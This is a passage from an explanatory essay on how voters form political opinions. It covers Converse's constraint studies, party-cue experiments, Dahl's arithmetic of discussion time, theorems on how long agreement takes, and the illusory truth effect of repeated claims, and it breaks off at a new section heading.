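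People can recognise a word they would not use themselves, so in 1960 the interviewers asked which party was more conservative and what that meant. About 37 percent could give no meaning. About 17 percent gave a broad one, such as the parties' attitudes to change or to the power of the federal government. Most of the rest thought it was only about how much public money a party spends, and some of them reversed the parties or the labels.

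### How well one opinion predicts another

A person might hold an ideology without being able to put it into words, so Converse measured *constraint*, which is how well a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinions on others. If people organise their views around a general picture of society, those who want the government to build housing should also tend to want federal aid for schools, even if they have never called themselves liberals.

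In 1958 the researchers asked the public and candidates for Congress similar questions on seven issues. Converse used a coefficient to measure how closely opinions on two issues were linked, based on pairs of people who differ on both. It is 1 if the person further left on one issue is always further left on the other, and 0 if this happens half the time.

| Average strength of the link | Candidates | Public |
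|---|---|---|
| Between two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Between two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Between a domestic and a foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Between an issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

Suppose two candidates disagreed on both housing and schools. Going by the average figure for domestic issues, the one further left on housing would also be further left on schools about three times in four. For two members of the public, it would be about six times in ten, not much better than a coin toss.

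Sometimes two opinions were linked in opposite directions among candidates and the public. Candidates who favoured federal aid to education also tended to favour an active foreign policy, with a coefficient of 0.35. Among the public, supporters of that aid leaned slightly towards isolationism, at −0.17. Using the candidates' pattern to predict the public's views on these issues would therefore have been less accurate than assuming no connection.

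Race was the exception. The public's answers on school desegregation and on fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing had a coefficient of 0.57, higher than for any other pair of issues. For the candidates it was only 0.31, although they were asked a different question about schools. Converse thought many ordinary people based both answers on how they felt about Black people, whereas politicians also had views on states' rights and on what the federal government should pay for.

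### Who puts the packages together

Logic explains little of the constraint among politicians. Nobody can consistently want higher spending, lower taxes and a healthier budget, but Americans who favoured more welfare spending were also keener than others on cutting taxes. Belief systems that look alike from outside can also contain opposite positions. The Shakers dressed plainly and withdrew from the world, like the Amish, but did not share their distrust of machines. They prized labour-saving devices and built a forerunner of the washing machine.

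Converse concluded that a tiny share of any population creatively combines many positions into a whole that looks logical. Other people receive it as a package and are told that if they believe one part, they will naturally believe the rest. They can learn which beliefs go together without learning why. Converse expected that most Americans had heard that Communists were atheists, but he would have been surprised if a quarter had even tried to explain the connection. The pairings are simpler than the reasons, so more people learn them, though many do not.

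In the earlier example of the twenty ballot claims, an ideology was a short list of what each side's view implies. According to Converse, a few people write that list, and everyone else copies the parts that reach them.

People who know little might still vote sensibly by copying better-informed people of their own class. Converse checked this by comparing occupation with party choice at each level. Among men, the link weakened steadily from the ideologues downward and disappeared among those who mentioned no issues. Among women, it was fairly constant across levels, which he attributed to wives voting with their husbands. He therefore doubted that much copying went on outside the family.

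### Opinions that changed like coin tosses

When asked the same policy question two years apart, only about 65% of people typically took the same side both times, and 50% would have done so by chance. Converse estimated from voting records that about 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side. People's party loyalty was far steadier than their opinion on any issue. Converse found this ironic, because in theory people support a party only to get the policies they want.

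People's answers in 1956 also predicted their 1960 answers as well as their 1958 answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers would have been the better predictor. Converse's explanation was that some people never changed their opinions and the rest answered at random. If so, when 65 percent of people take the same side in two interviews, only about 30 percent have a real opinion. The other 70 percent would match their earlier answer half the time, which accounts for the remaining 35 percent.

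He tested this model on the question about private business, housing and electric power, which was the most ideological question and had the least stable answers. The model fitted almost perfectly and implied that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had a real opinion on the subject. It fitted other questions somewhat less well, probably because a small number of people had genuinely changed their minds.

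Converse thought that the public did have opinions, but that different people had them on different issues. One man might follow race policy and know little about foreign aid, while his neighbour did the reverse. Among people who had real opinions on both of two issues, those opinions were correlated almost as strongly as the candidates' were.

### Vague questions or missing opinions

Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, attributed the inconsistency in people's answers to vague survey questions. Someone with a steady opinion may answer a vague question differently on different days because they read it differently or can't tell which of the offered answers is closest to their view. When Achen estimated this measurement error and corrected Converse's data for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

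Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008), in *The Strength of Issues*, reduced measurement error by averaging each person's answers to many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy. The more questions they averaged, the more stable people's positions became, until they were nearly as stable as party loyalty. The averaged positions also predicted presidential votes much better than single answers did.

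However, averaging cannot show on its own why the answers vary. Imagine two populations, each with equal numbers leaning left and right.

- In population A, everybody has a firm leaning but gives the wrong answer about 15 percent of the time because the questions are vague.
- In population B, half the people have a firm leaning and always report it, and the other half toss a coin for every answer.

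In both populations, 75 percent of people give the same answer to the same question in two interviews. If researchers average *k* questions, the correlation between the two interviews is the same in both:

correlation = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/*k*)

The correlation between two interviews is 0.50 with one question and 0.91 with the average of ten. In population B the coin-tossers' averages fall near the middle, where they hardly affect the correlation, so the population appears to hold opinions although half of it has none. A third interview would not distinguish the two populations, because in both 62.5 percent would give the same answer all three times. A fourth would, since 53 percent of A and 56 percent of B would answer the same way every time.

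A better method is to find out whose answers change between interviews. If vague questions are to blame, nearly everyone's answers should be unstable to a similar degree. Earlier researchers had compared people with more and less general political knowledge and often found small differences. In *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019) looked instead at whether people could place the parties or candidates on the correct sides of the issues they were asked about. To exclude lucky guesses, they required a correct placement in both interviews.

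An American survey asked the same people four economic questions in 1972 and 1976. Among people who placed the candidates correctly on none of the questions, the correlation between their average answers in the two years was 0.36. Among those who placed them correctly on all four, it was 0.88. When the same people were grouped by general knowledge instead, the correlation ranged only from 0.57 to 0.67. Across six such comparisons from the United States and Britain, the average correlation rose from 0.34 for people with no correct placements to 0.82 for people with four.

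Averaging more questions barely made opinions look more stable among people who knew none of the positions. This counts strongly against Achen's explanation, because averaging should reveal a steady opinion wherever one exists. Still, these people may not have been answering at random. Zaller and Feldman (1992) had suggested that people hold conflicting considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind, so even people who had given the subject some thought would give unstable answers.

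On most issues, people who knew their party's position but disagreed with it also had unstable views. The exceptions were mostly issues that are easy to grasp, such as abortion and the legalisation of marijuana. Comparing these people with those who agreed with their party probably overstates the difference somewhat, because someone who shares his party's view but ticks the wrong box in the first interview counts as disagreeing, and then looks unstable when he answers correctly the next time.

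Freeder and colleagues estimated that 20 to 40 percent of Americans have stable views on a given policy issue. They do not say whether these people chose their party for its position or took the position from their party, because their data fit both explanations.

Converse's figures also come from a period when the parties overlapped a good deal. *Static Stability and Evolving Constraint*, which compares surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, reports fairly stable preferences in all three periods and increasingly ideological thinking over time. We would expect that increase if clearer differences between the parties make it easier to learn which positions go together. But a rise in constraint doesn't mean more people reason from principles, since people who adopt more of a party's positions will also have more consistent opinions.

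Coppock and Green (2022) tested for this kind of reasoning more directly, by checking whether a change in one opinion moves related opinions. They found no such effect even among political elites, whose opinions go together at any one time. One of their experiments suggested that elites may be more likely to be criticized for inconsistent positions. If that is the main reason their opinions go together, even the politicians' constraint comes largely from social pressure.

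### Party against policy

Surveys can't easily separate people who follow their party from people who chose it for its policies. In an experiment, researchers can change the party's stated position and keep the policy the same. That position is a *cue*, a signal from a party, group or known person that people use to decide which side to take.

Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, had students read a news article about either a generous or a harsh welfare proposal. Some articles also reported which party supported it. When students knew their party's position, their opinions depended almost entirely on it. The proposal's content and their own ideology made very little difference, even when they read carefully. They denied that their party had influenced them, though they thought it had influenced other people.

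Cohen also found that the party's support changed what students believed the policy would do and which moral values they associated with it. A student could therefore give sincere reasons for backing his party's proposal without knowing that the party's support had helped produce them.

These studies were small, with 28 to 79 students in each, and hardly any of the students can have known the invented proposals beforehand. Larger experiments have found that policy content matters more than these did. Adam Berinsky (2009) asked 4,019 American adults about military intervention in South Korea. Support rose by 12 to 22 percent when he told them that both parties were in favour instead of both being opposed. Changing the reasons for intervening and the likely casualties moved support by 5 to 12 percent.

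Donald Trump had at different times made both liberal and conservative statements on the same issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could therefore truthfully tell some people that he supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they heard was his. The people most likely to follow him in either direction were those who knew little about politics, strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who described themselves as conservatives. If "conservative" had stood for a set of principles, the self-described conservatives should have been the hardest to move to the left. A later paper, *Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, notes that Democrats also responded to a cue from Barack Obama, though the evidence for Trump's cues was stronger.

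In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two reforms that cut back welfare in Finland. Voters generally like welfare programmes, but their views shifted in response to the cuts when their preferred party had introduced them. This may be one reason why governments often lose few votes over such cuts.

Arguments can still persuade people who know that their party's leader disagrees. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 short messages on 24 policy issues with 4,531 Americans. Each message gave arguments and evidence for one side, and some people also learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the other. The leader's position moved opinions, often by more than the message did, but the message had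 about the same effect whether or not people knew that their leader disagreed. People seemed to treat the two as separate pieces of evidence and add them together.

This fits Downs's account better than the idea that voters are blindly loyal. A voter with little time can reasonably treat his party's position as evidence and still weigh an argument when he hears one. In daily life he hears his party's position much more often than a good argument against it, so he usually sides with the party.

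A study by the psychologist Ryan McKay and a colleague points the same way. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people relied less on party cues when they had clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder about politics made no measurable difference. Schumpeter had blamed careless political judgement on a lack of responsibility rather than a lack of facts, but in this experiment, at least, giving people facts that were easy to absorb helped.

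### Following a group, with the ideas attached

A package of opinions may form without anyone designing it. Seckin, Aiyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics*, simulated a population split evenly between groups A and B, in which nobody had any real opinion about lattes at first. The simulated people met at random, picked up one another's beliefs, and adjusted their own to make them more coherent. By the end, nearly everyone associated lattes with group A, members of A liked them, and members of B disliked them. This happened only when people influenced one another strongly enough and had some desire for coherence. The simulation can't show that real party programmes arise this way, but it does show that people can come to share a package of opinions without any reason for it.

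People's policy views can also shape how they feel about groups. Across several groups and issues, *Policy Basis of Group Sentiments* finds support for the idea that people feel more warmly towards groups that share their policy views. It also cites research in which views on welfare shaped attitudes towards African Americans, the reverse of the order Converse had in mind. Some people choose their side because of an issue they care about, but they probably then take many of their other opinions from that side, since few people have time to form their own view on everything else.

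For most people, then, "falling back on an ideology" means following a group, usually a party, and accepting its ideas. Someone who joined a party because of abortion may also adopt its views on taxes and foreign aid, and sincerely believe its arguments for them. Many others never learn a party's positions and give whatever answer comes to mind. In both cases, how good the opinion is depends heavily on who prompted it.

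## 1970: how discussion time grows with the number of people

If most people's opinions depend on who prompted them, one remedy, proposed by Dewey, is for people to hear one another's reasons face to face. In his 1970 book *After the Revolution?*, the American political scientist Robert Dahl calculated how much time this would take and found it discouragingly long for any group larger than a village.

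### Ten minutes each

In *On Democracy*, Dahl (1998) used a table to show how discussion time grows with the number of people at a meeting, assuming that they speak one at a time and each get the same number of minutes.

| People | Ten minutes each | Thirty minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 5 hours |
| 50 | 8 hours | 25 hours |
| 500 | 83 hours (10 eight-hour days) | 250 hours (31 days) |
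| 1,000 | 167 hours (21 days) | 500 hours (63 days) |
| 10,000 | 1,667 hours (208 days) | 5,000 hours (625 days) |

Greek city-states typically had between 2,000 and 10,000 citizens, and Athens had perhaps 60,000 at its height. If each of those Athenians had spoken for ten minutes on a single question, hearing them all would have taken 1,250 eight-hour days.

Electing representatives does not remove the limit on discussion. When Dahl wrote, the average US House district had more than 400,000 adults. A member who talked with each of them for ten minutes, eight hours a day and every day of the year, would need more than twenty years.

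Better technology doesn't solve this problem either. Dahl (1984), in *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, pointed out that electronic communication can overcome distance, but the time needed is still the number of messages multiplied by the time each one takes. A million people can post their opinions online in the same minute, but one person reading them all at ten seconds each would need 347 eight-hour days.

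Dahl called the general rule the law of time and numbers. The more citizens a democracy has, the less they can take part directly in its decisions, and the more they must delegate. He did not conclude that democracies should be small, because larger ones can deal with more of the problems that matter to their citizens. A town of a few thousand people can let many of them speak, but it cannot defend itself against a large state or manage a modern economy. Dahl saw no way to escape this trade-off.

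He also warned against reading the table too literally. He wrote that it would be absurd to assume that everybody wants to speak. Some people find that others have already made their point, some have made up their minds, and some have stage fright. A lot of discussion also happens outside the meeting. But if only a few people speak, they in effect represent everyone else, except in voting, and nothing ensures that they resemble the people they speak for. Dahl thought this was a good reason to elect representatives instead. He estimated that probably well under a hundred people could speak in one meeting.

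### Who speaks at a town meeting

Many small towns in Vermont still decide local business at a meeting open to all voters, so researchers can count who attends and who speaks. Dahl used the records of 1,129 such meetings, held between 1970 and 1994 in towns of fewer than 4,500 residents. On average, 19 percent of eligible voters attended and 7 percent spoke. The average meeting had 139 people at its fullest, and 45 of them spoke at least once. It lasted almost four hours, so each speaker had about five minutes in total, in turns of about 80 seconds.

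So about one voter in fourteen speaks, even in places this small. The political scientist Frank Bryan, who collected the Vermont data with his students, looked for conditions that encourage people to talk. His *Democracy as Public Talk* reports that 46 percent of those present spoke at daytime meetings and 39 percent at evening ones, mostly because daytime meetings were longer, averaging 3 hours 48 minutes against two and a half hours. The share who spoke fell as the number of people present rose, but it did not depend on how full the hall was. Bryan also cites a study of college classes in which about seven students took part whatever the size of the class.

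Dahl observed that people stay home when they know the agenda is trivial, so low attendance is not always a sign of indifference. When his own town in Connecticut was sharply divided on a question, so many people came that they overflowed the high school auditorium, and a second meeting for those who had not got in was just as large. People therefore tend to have the least time each to speak on the questions that most need discussion. But educated and affluent people did not dominate the talk in Vermont, so the people who speak may be more like the rest than Dahl feared.

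### Pairs, assemblies and layers

People could talk in pairs instead of addressing the whole group one at a time, with many conversations going on at once. For everyone to talk with everyone else, a group of *n* people needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 conversations, which is 45 for ten people and nearly 50 million for 10,000. Holding them at the same time does not help much, because each person still has to talk with all the others. At ten minutes a conversation, 10,000 people would need 208 eight-hour days, about as long as if each spoke for ten minutes in one assembly.

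A much faster method is to work in layers. People meet in groups of ten for 100 minutes, and each group sends one delegate to a new group of ten, which does the same. Each round cuts the number of people to a tenth, so eight rounds are enough for 100 million.

| People | Conversations if everyone meets in pairs | Time, in pairs or in one assembly | Time, in layers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | about 1.5 hours | 1 hour 40 minutes |
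| 1,000 | 499,500 | 21 eight-hour days | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 208 days | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 100 million | about 5 quadrillion | about 5,700 years | 13 hours 20 minutes |

Nine people in ten would go home after the first 100 minutes. But each member of the last group would have only ten minutes to speak for ten million people.

Some arguments would get lost, because an argument has to be passed on seven times between the first round and the last. If delegates pass on any given argument 80 percent of the time, one that only a single group thought of has a 21 percent chance of reaching the last round.

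Whole points of view can disappear too. Suppose that 55 percent of the country favours a measure and 45 percent opposes it, that groups of ten form at random, and that each group sends a delegate who shares its majority's view, tossing a coin if it splits five to five. Opponents make up 38 percent of the delegates after the first round, 22 percent after the second, 3 percent after the third, and practically none after the fourth. The final ten people reach the same result as a referendum, but they all agree from the start, and nobody is there to argue for the view that nearly half the country holds.

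If somebody controls who sits in which group, the result can also be wrong. To win, a view needs six of the last ten delegates, each of whom needs six supporters in the group below, and so on through all eight levels. In the worst case, a view could win with only 6^8, or about 1.7 million, carefully placed supporters, which is 1.7 percent of a population of 100 million.

Groups can lose less if they send a middle position to the next group instead of the majority's. Goel and Lee (2016), in *Towards large-scale deliberative decision-making*, studied a process in which groups of three choose one participant, whose opinion then counts for all three in later groups, until one person's opinion counts for everybody. Three people who want tax rates of 10, 20 and 90 percent will settle on 20 if they vote, because two of them prefer it to any higher rate and two prefer it to any lower one. The person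 who wants 90 percent has no more influence than if he had wanted 30. In a group of two, nobody can outvote an extreme partner, so any fair compromise moves a long way towards him.

Goel and Lee proved that groups of three can come very close to the median opinion of the whole population. Under a few natural conditions, groups of two can't, even when all opinions lie on one line. The average number of meetings per person grows with the square of the logarithm of the population. If the population grows from 10,000 to 100 million, each person therefore attends about four times as many meetings on average, while a single assembly would take 10,000 times as long.

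As they point out, an important limit of their result is that nobody in the model learns anything. The process finds the middle of the opinions people brought with them, even if they got those opinions from their parties. The result also requires that any three people have some option that beats every other in a majority vote among them, which is true when the options lie on a line but not for every set of policies. In a different model, people form coalitions around proposals they prefer to the status quo, and two coalitions at a time merge around a compromise. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2022) proved in *Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* that the number of these compromises can be exponentially large in the worst case.

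### How much talk agreement needs

Dahl's arithmetic covers how long people speak but not what they need to tell each other. The mathematical study of that question for ideal reasoners began in 1976 with a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. It concerns two honest, perfectly rational people who start with the same probabilities for everything and then learn different things. If each knows the other's current probability for some claim, knows that the other knows his, and so on, the two probabilities must be equal. If one of them thinks a claim is 30 percent likely and hears the other put it at 70 percent, he should conclude that she has seen something he has not and change his estimate, even if she never tells him what it was.

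The two do not usually agree at once. Each revises an estimate after hearing the other's, announces the new one, and so on until the estimates meet. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked whether this conversation might take absurdly long, which would explain why real people fail to agree. He had expected that it might. Instead he proved that for the two to come within a distance ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, they need a number of messages of the order of

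1 / (δε²)

Two people can be 90 percent sure of agreeing to within ten percentage points after exchanging 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, multiplied by some constant. This number does not depend on how much either of them knows. The messages can be crude, with only two bits in each.

For *N* people the bound is *Nd*²/(δε²), where *d* is the largest number of steps a message needs to get from one person to another. If everyone communicates through a single coordinator, *d* is always 2, so the bound on messages per person does not grow with the group. This guarantees agreement only for each pair separately. To make it likely that all pairs agree at once, Aaronson's method requires a δ smaller by a factor of *N*², so the bound on the total grows with *N*³. Even so, ideal reasoners avoid the worst of Dahl's law, because they can summarize everything they know in an estimate that others know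 how to interpret.

This takes a lot of thinking. Aaronson showed that people with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. The effort required does not depend on how much they know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion for the accuracy above. He acknowledged that the procedure was not practical.

Aaronson came to think that the theory's most unrealistic assumption was that everyone starts with the same probabilities. Under that assumption, two people differ only because they have had different experiences, which they weigh by the same standard. But five-year-olds at Sunday school are to some extent learning how probable each religion is from their teacher, rather than using probabilities they already have to judge what the teacher says. An ideology probably works similarly, since it affects how much weight a person gives to later evidence.

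Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, a paper about agreement between people and AI systems, dropped the assumption of a shared starting point. The number of messages that guarantees agreement then grows in proportion to the number of possible states of the world. The twenty yes-or-no ballot claims discussed earlier have 1,048,576 combinations, so the guarantee for two people takes about a million messages instead of a thousand. The number of messages also grows by up to the seventh power of the number of participants, so doubling the group can multiply it by 128. Agents with limited computing power face a further exponential slowdown.

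These are upper limits, and a better procedure might need far fewer messages. Nayebi also argued that the minimum number of messages grows with the square of the number of participants. This seems too high, because it counts a separate exchange for every pair. In his example, the participants must agree on the sum of numbers that each holds privately. They could send their numbers to one coordinator and get the total back, which takes about two messages per person.

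### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Agreement is only useful if people agree on something true or at least sensible. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect reasoners can fail badly at this. In a small version of its example, three people each hold a secret digit from 0 to 9. They win a prize if they can name the last digit of the sum of the first and second people's digits, and the last digit of the sum of the second and third people's digits. The prize is slightly larger if both answers are zero.

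Whatever digit a person holds, all 100 possible answers look equally likely to him, so each of the three proposes "zero and zero" because it carries the larger prize. They agree immediately, and nobody learns anything from the others' proposals. They are right one time in a hundred, but would have been right every time if each had announced his digit.

Bedaywi and colleagues concluded that agreement becomes "less and less reliable" as more people each hold a part of the information. They also proved a minimum quality for decisions made once people reach an agreement that further exchanges of opinion can't change. If choosing well requires telling 100 situations apart, two people in such an agreement are guaranteed at least 10 percent of the best possible result, and ten people only about 1.6 percent. These are worst-case figures, and results on real problems may be better.

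Lasting agreement can also be slow to reach. Imagine two people who each hold a number from 1 to 1,000. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and the pair must decide which. Someone holding 1 or 1,000 has reason to guess "equal", and anyone else has reason to guess "different". If both announce "different", they learn only that neither number is 1 or 1,000. If both repeat "different", they rule out 2 and 999, and this can continue for up to about 500 rounds. If each instead says only whether their number is odd or even, they know the answer at once.

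In both examples, people do worse because they share their conclusions when they could have shared a small part of what they know. Votes, endorsements and most soundbites are conclusions. This result applies to politics better than the rest of the theory does, because it does not depend on people being perfectly rational.

Most of the rest applies poorly to real voters. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 percent. If both were ideal reasoners with the same starting point, Alice should expect Bob's new estimate to be 90 percent on average. Hardly anyone expects to have that effect in a real conversation. Citizens also have interests in the outcome, suspect each other of having them, and do not know what kind of evidence a stranger's opinion rests on. The theorems still help identify the difficulty.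 The length of the conversation would not be a serious obstacle for two people who trusted each other completely and started from the same assumptions, but most voters are strangers, and many start from opposed ideologies.

### Small groups and right answers

Experiments with real people give more encouraging results for short discussions. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event. A speaker asked eight questions with numerical answers, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave people 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five, which had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

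The average of the whole crowd's first answers had 52 percent less error than a typical individual's answer. This is the "wisdom of crowds", in which people's separate mistakes partly cancel out. But the average of four group answers, from 20 people, had about half the error of the average of 1,400 separate first answers. The improvement did not come from having a second try, because second answers were less than 3 percent better than first ones on the four questions that the groups had not discussed.

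Navajas and colleagues found that discussion made answers more alike within each group and more different between groups. The groups were wrong in different directions, so their mistakes cancelled when averaged. Averaging one person's revised answer from each of five groups gave a better estimate than averaging all 5,180 first answers. In one large discussion, by contrast, everybody can pick up the same mistake.

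The groups also seem to have reasoned. Their answers were more accurate than those from any of seven simple rules for combining the members' first answers, such as taking the average or following the most confident person. In a laboratory follow-up, 100 participants rated "We shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of what they had done.

Nobody has a stake in the height of the Eiffel Tower, and most people will accept a better argument about it. Political questions are harder because many people may lean the same wrong way, and a larger vote then gives worse results. If each person is right only 45 percent of the time, a majority of three is right about 43 percent of the time, a majority of 101 about 16 percent, and a majority of 1,001 less than one time in a thousand. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2023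 study by Baccini and colleagues, who found that small groups were more likely than large ones to reach the right answer, depending on how strong the bias was. It also cites a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues in which social influence made political judgements more accurate and less polarised. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general fear that talking about politics makes people's judgement worse, though it probably matters who is talking to whom.

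It is hard to hold the same national debate twice, once with everybody and once with delegates, so Berger, Singer and colleagues (2026) simulated both in *The epistemic advantages of representative deliberation*. Their model has 500 reasons for or against a proposal, each with a weight, and the right answer is the side with the greater total weight. Each of 169 simulated people starts with seven reasons. In full deliberation, one person at a time shares a reason with everybody. In representative deliberation, 13 groups of 13 talk separately for half the time. Each group then sends one representative, who collects seven of the group's strongest reasons, and the 13 representatives talk for the other half.

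With five rounds of talk, the representatives did about 4 percent better than the full assembly. The two were nearly equal at 30 rounds, and at 1,000 rounds the assembly did about 6 percent better, because its members had heard many reasons that the representatives had not. When a few reasons accounted for most of the total weight, the assembly never did as well as the representatives.

The results changed when each person could remember only seven reasons. If people dropped their weakest reasons, the assembly at best matched the representatives in long discussions. If they preferred to drop reasons that went against their current view, the representatives did better at every length of discussion, by up to about 5 percent. The assembly usually got stuck within ten rounds, after which nobody changed their mind. Bringing together representatives from different groups restarted the exchange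 of reasons.

These representatives are much better than real ones. They have no interests of their own, never distort a reason, and agree with everyone else on how strong it is and which side it favours. They also carry upward the strongest reasons on either side. The delegates in the layers of ten carried only their group's majority view, so the minority's case was lost. How well a system of delegates works therefore depends a good deal on whether they bring reasons or only a verdict.

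### Paying for the time

In *Why Millions Can Deliberate*, Vlahos (2026), who directs the Center for Democracy Innovation at the National Civic League in the United States, argues that writers on democracy have blamed the number of citizens for a problem that comes mostly from how societies organise work. He thinks that when people say a million citizens cannot deliberate, they often mean that a million citizens cannot all stop working, travel, prepare and talk without disrupting the economy. He points out that Athens paid citizens to take part. A council chosen by lot prepared much of the business, but an assembly open to all citizens made the decisions and could reject the council's proposals. He wants modern states to treat political participation as work, with paid time like that for jury duty, and perhaps national days for making decisions together.

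One paid day a year would be affordable, since it is about 0.4 percent of a full-time working year of 2,000 hours. It also isn't hard to seat a whole country in groups of ten, because the groups can all meet at once. Vlahos is therefore right that numbers alone don't prevent millions of people from deliberating.

Millions of people cannot all hear one another speak. A paid eight-hour day is long enough for 48 people to speak for ten minutes each, and no change to the working week would give a whole nation time to do the same. Even in Athens, as Dahl noted, the assembly could hold only a small fraction of the citizens. A group of ten that spent the day discussing San Francisco's 25 ballot measures would have 19 minutes for each measure, or less than two minutes per person. Pay would also do little to make people prepare, since each of them would still have almost no chance of deciding the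 result. The same money would buy far more discussion for a random sample of a few hundred citizens, which is the idea behind the deliberative polls that began in 1994.

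## 1977 to 1992: repeated claims and shorter political messages

Few people will ever be paid to spend a day discussing a ballot measure. Most of what they learn about it comes from what Downs called the stream of free information, and they hear some claims many times. In 1977, three psychologists found that repeating a claim makes it seem truer.

Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students to rate how certain they were that each of 60 plausible statements was true or false. Few students were likely to know the answers. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a later paper on the same effect, gives as examples the true statement that in Malaysia the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail too, and the false statement that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. The students did the task three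 times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time while others appeared only once. Ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, and stayed the same for the rest. Psychologists call this the *illusory truth effect*.

### Ease as a sign of truth

The usual explanation is that people process a claim more easily the second time and, without noticing why, take that ease as a sign that the claim is true. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people also find a claim more believable when its colour makes it easier to read. The best support for the explanation comes from an experiment in which the effect of repetition reversed after people learned to associate ease with falsehood.

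This is often a sensible heuristic. A coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, and a claim made by several unconnected people is more likely to be true than one made by a single stranger. Checking a claim takes time, while the feeling of ease takes no extra effort. But the feeling is a poor guide to where the repetition came from. One advertiser who repeats a claim often enough can have much the same effect as many separate speakers, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Downs expected people with money to gain influence by paying for persuasion, and they can buy repetition.

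The same paper cites Hassan and Barber (2021), who found that a claim's perceived truth rises most at the second hearing and by less each time after that, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of hearings. If campaign slogans worked the same way, hearing one 32 times would raise its perceived truth only five times as much as hearing it twice.

### How large the effect is

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some small studies with weak results were never published. After correcting for this, they put the effect at 0.37 standard deviations, which means that a typical person rates repeated statements as truer than about 64 percent of people rate new ones.

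The size of the effect depended heavily on what people were doing when they first saw or heard a statement. The effect was 0.47 if they only read or listened, and 0.42 if they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting the statement was. If they had to judge whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. Briefly considering whether a statement is true therefore seems to give a good deal of protection, although some studies suggest that this wears off after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. People mostly hear political claims while driving, cooking or waiting for the weather forecast, when nobody asks them to judge whether the claims are true.

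The effect was also weaker for news headlines (0.17) than for the trivia and general-knowledge statements that most studies use (0.41). This may be because the headline studies did not always choose items that people would be unsure about, or because readers are warier of social media posts. The headline figure is probably still the better guide to political news.

*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (Fazio et al., 2015) found that repetition made false claims, such as that the Atlantic is the largest ocean on Earth, more believable even to people who knew enough to reject them. The study's standard for knowledge was fairly lenient, however. In one version, a falsehood counted as known if 60 percent of a separate group had answered correctly. In another, participants had to pick the true statement when shown it beside the false one, which is easier than spotting a falsehood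 on its own. Later work has found that repetition does little to make plainly absurd claims more believable. Knowledge probably protects people when it is firm and comes to mind quickly, but much political knowledge is neither firm nor quick to come to mind.

Two experiments from 2026 show how much the effect of repetition depends on the material. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, showed 165 people statements laid out as Instagram posts. They chose statements so obscure that their actual truth made no measurable difference to the answers. The odds that a person would call a statement true were about seven times as high if they had seen it a few minutes earlier. Visible "likes" did not weaken the effect. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*,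 used conspiracy theories, on which many people already have a view. On a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), one repetition raised the average rating from 2.83 to 2.91. For false trivia statements that had seemed equally plausible, the average rose from 2.80 to 2.95.

A shift of 0.08 on a six-point scale is too small to change a sceptic's mind. If the logarithmic pattern held, hearing a statement 32 times would add about 0.4, but this is a guess, because most experiments repeat a statement only once. The effect matters more on questions where people have no view, and Converse's surveys suggest that most voters have no view on many policy questions.

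The experiments have other limits. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect appears reliably only when people judge repeated and new statements together. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) points out that most studies never check whether repetition specifically makes statements seem truer, since familiarity can also make things seem more likeable or important. Any of these effects could help a campaign, but only an increase in perceived truth is a change of belief. Ye and colleagues had some concerns about the methods of 139 of the 182 studies they reviewed, mainly because the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. The effects reported in those studies did not differ significantly from those in the rest.

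### From 43 seconds to nine

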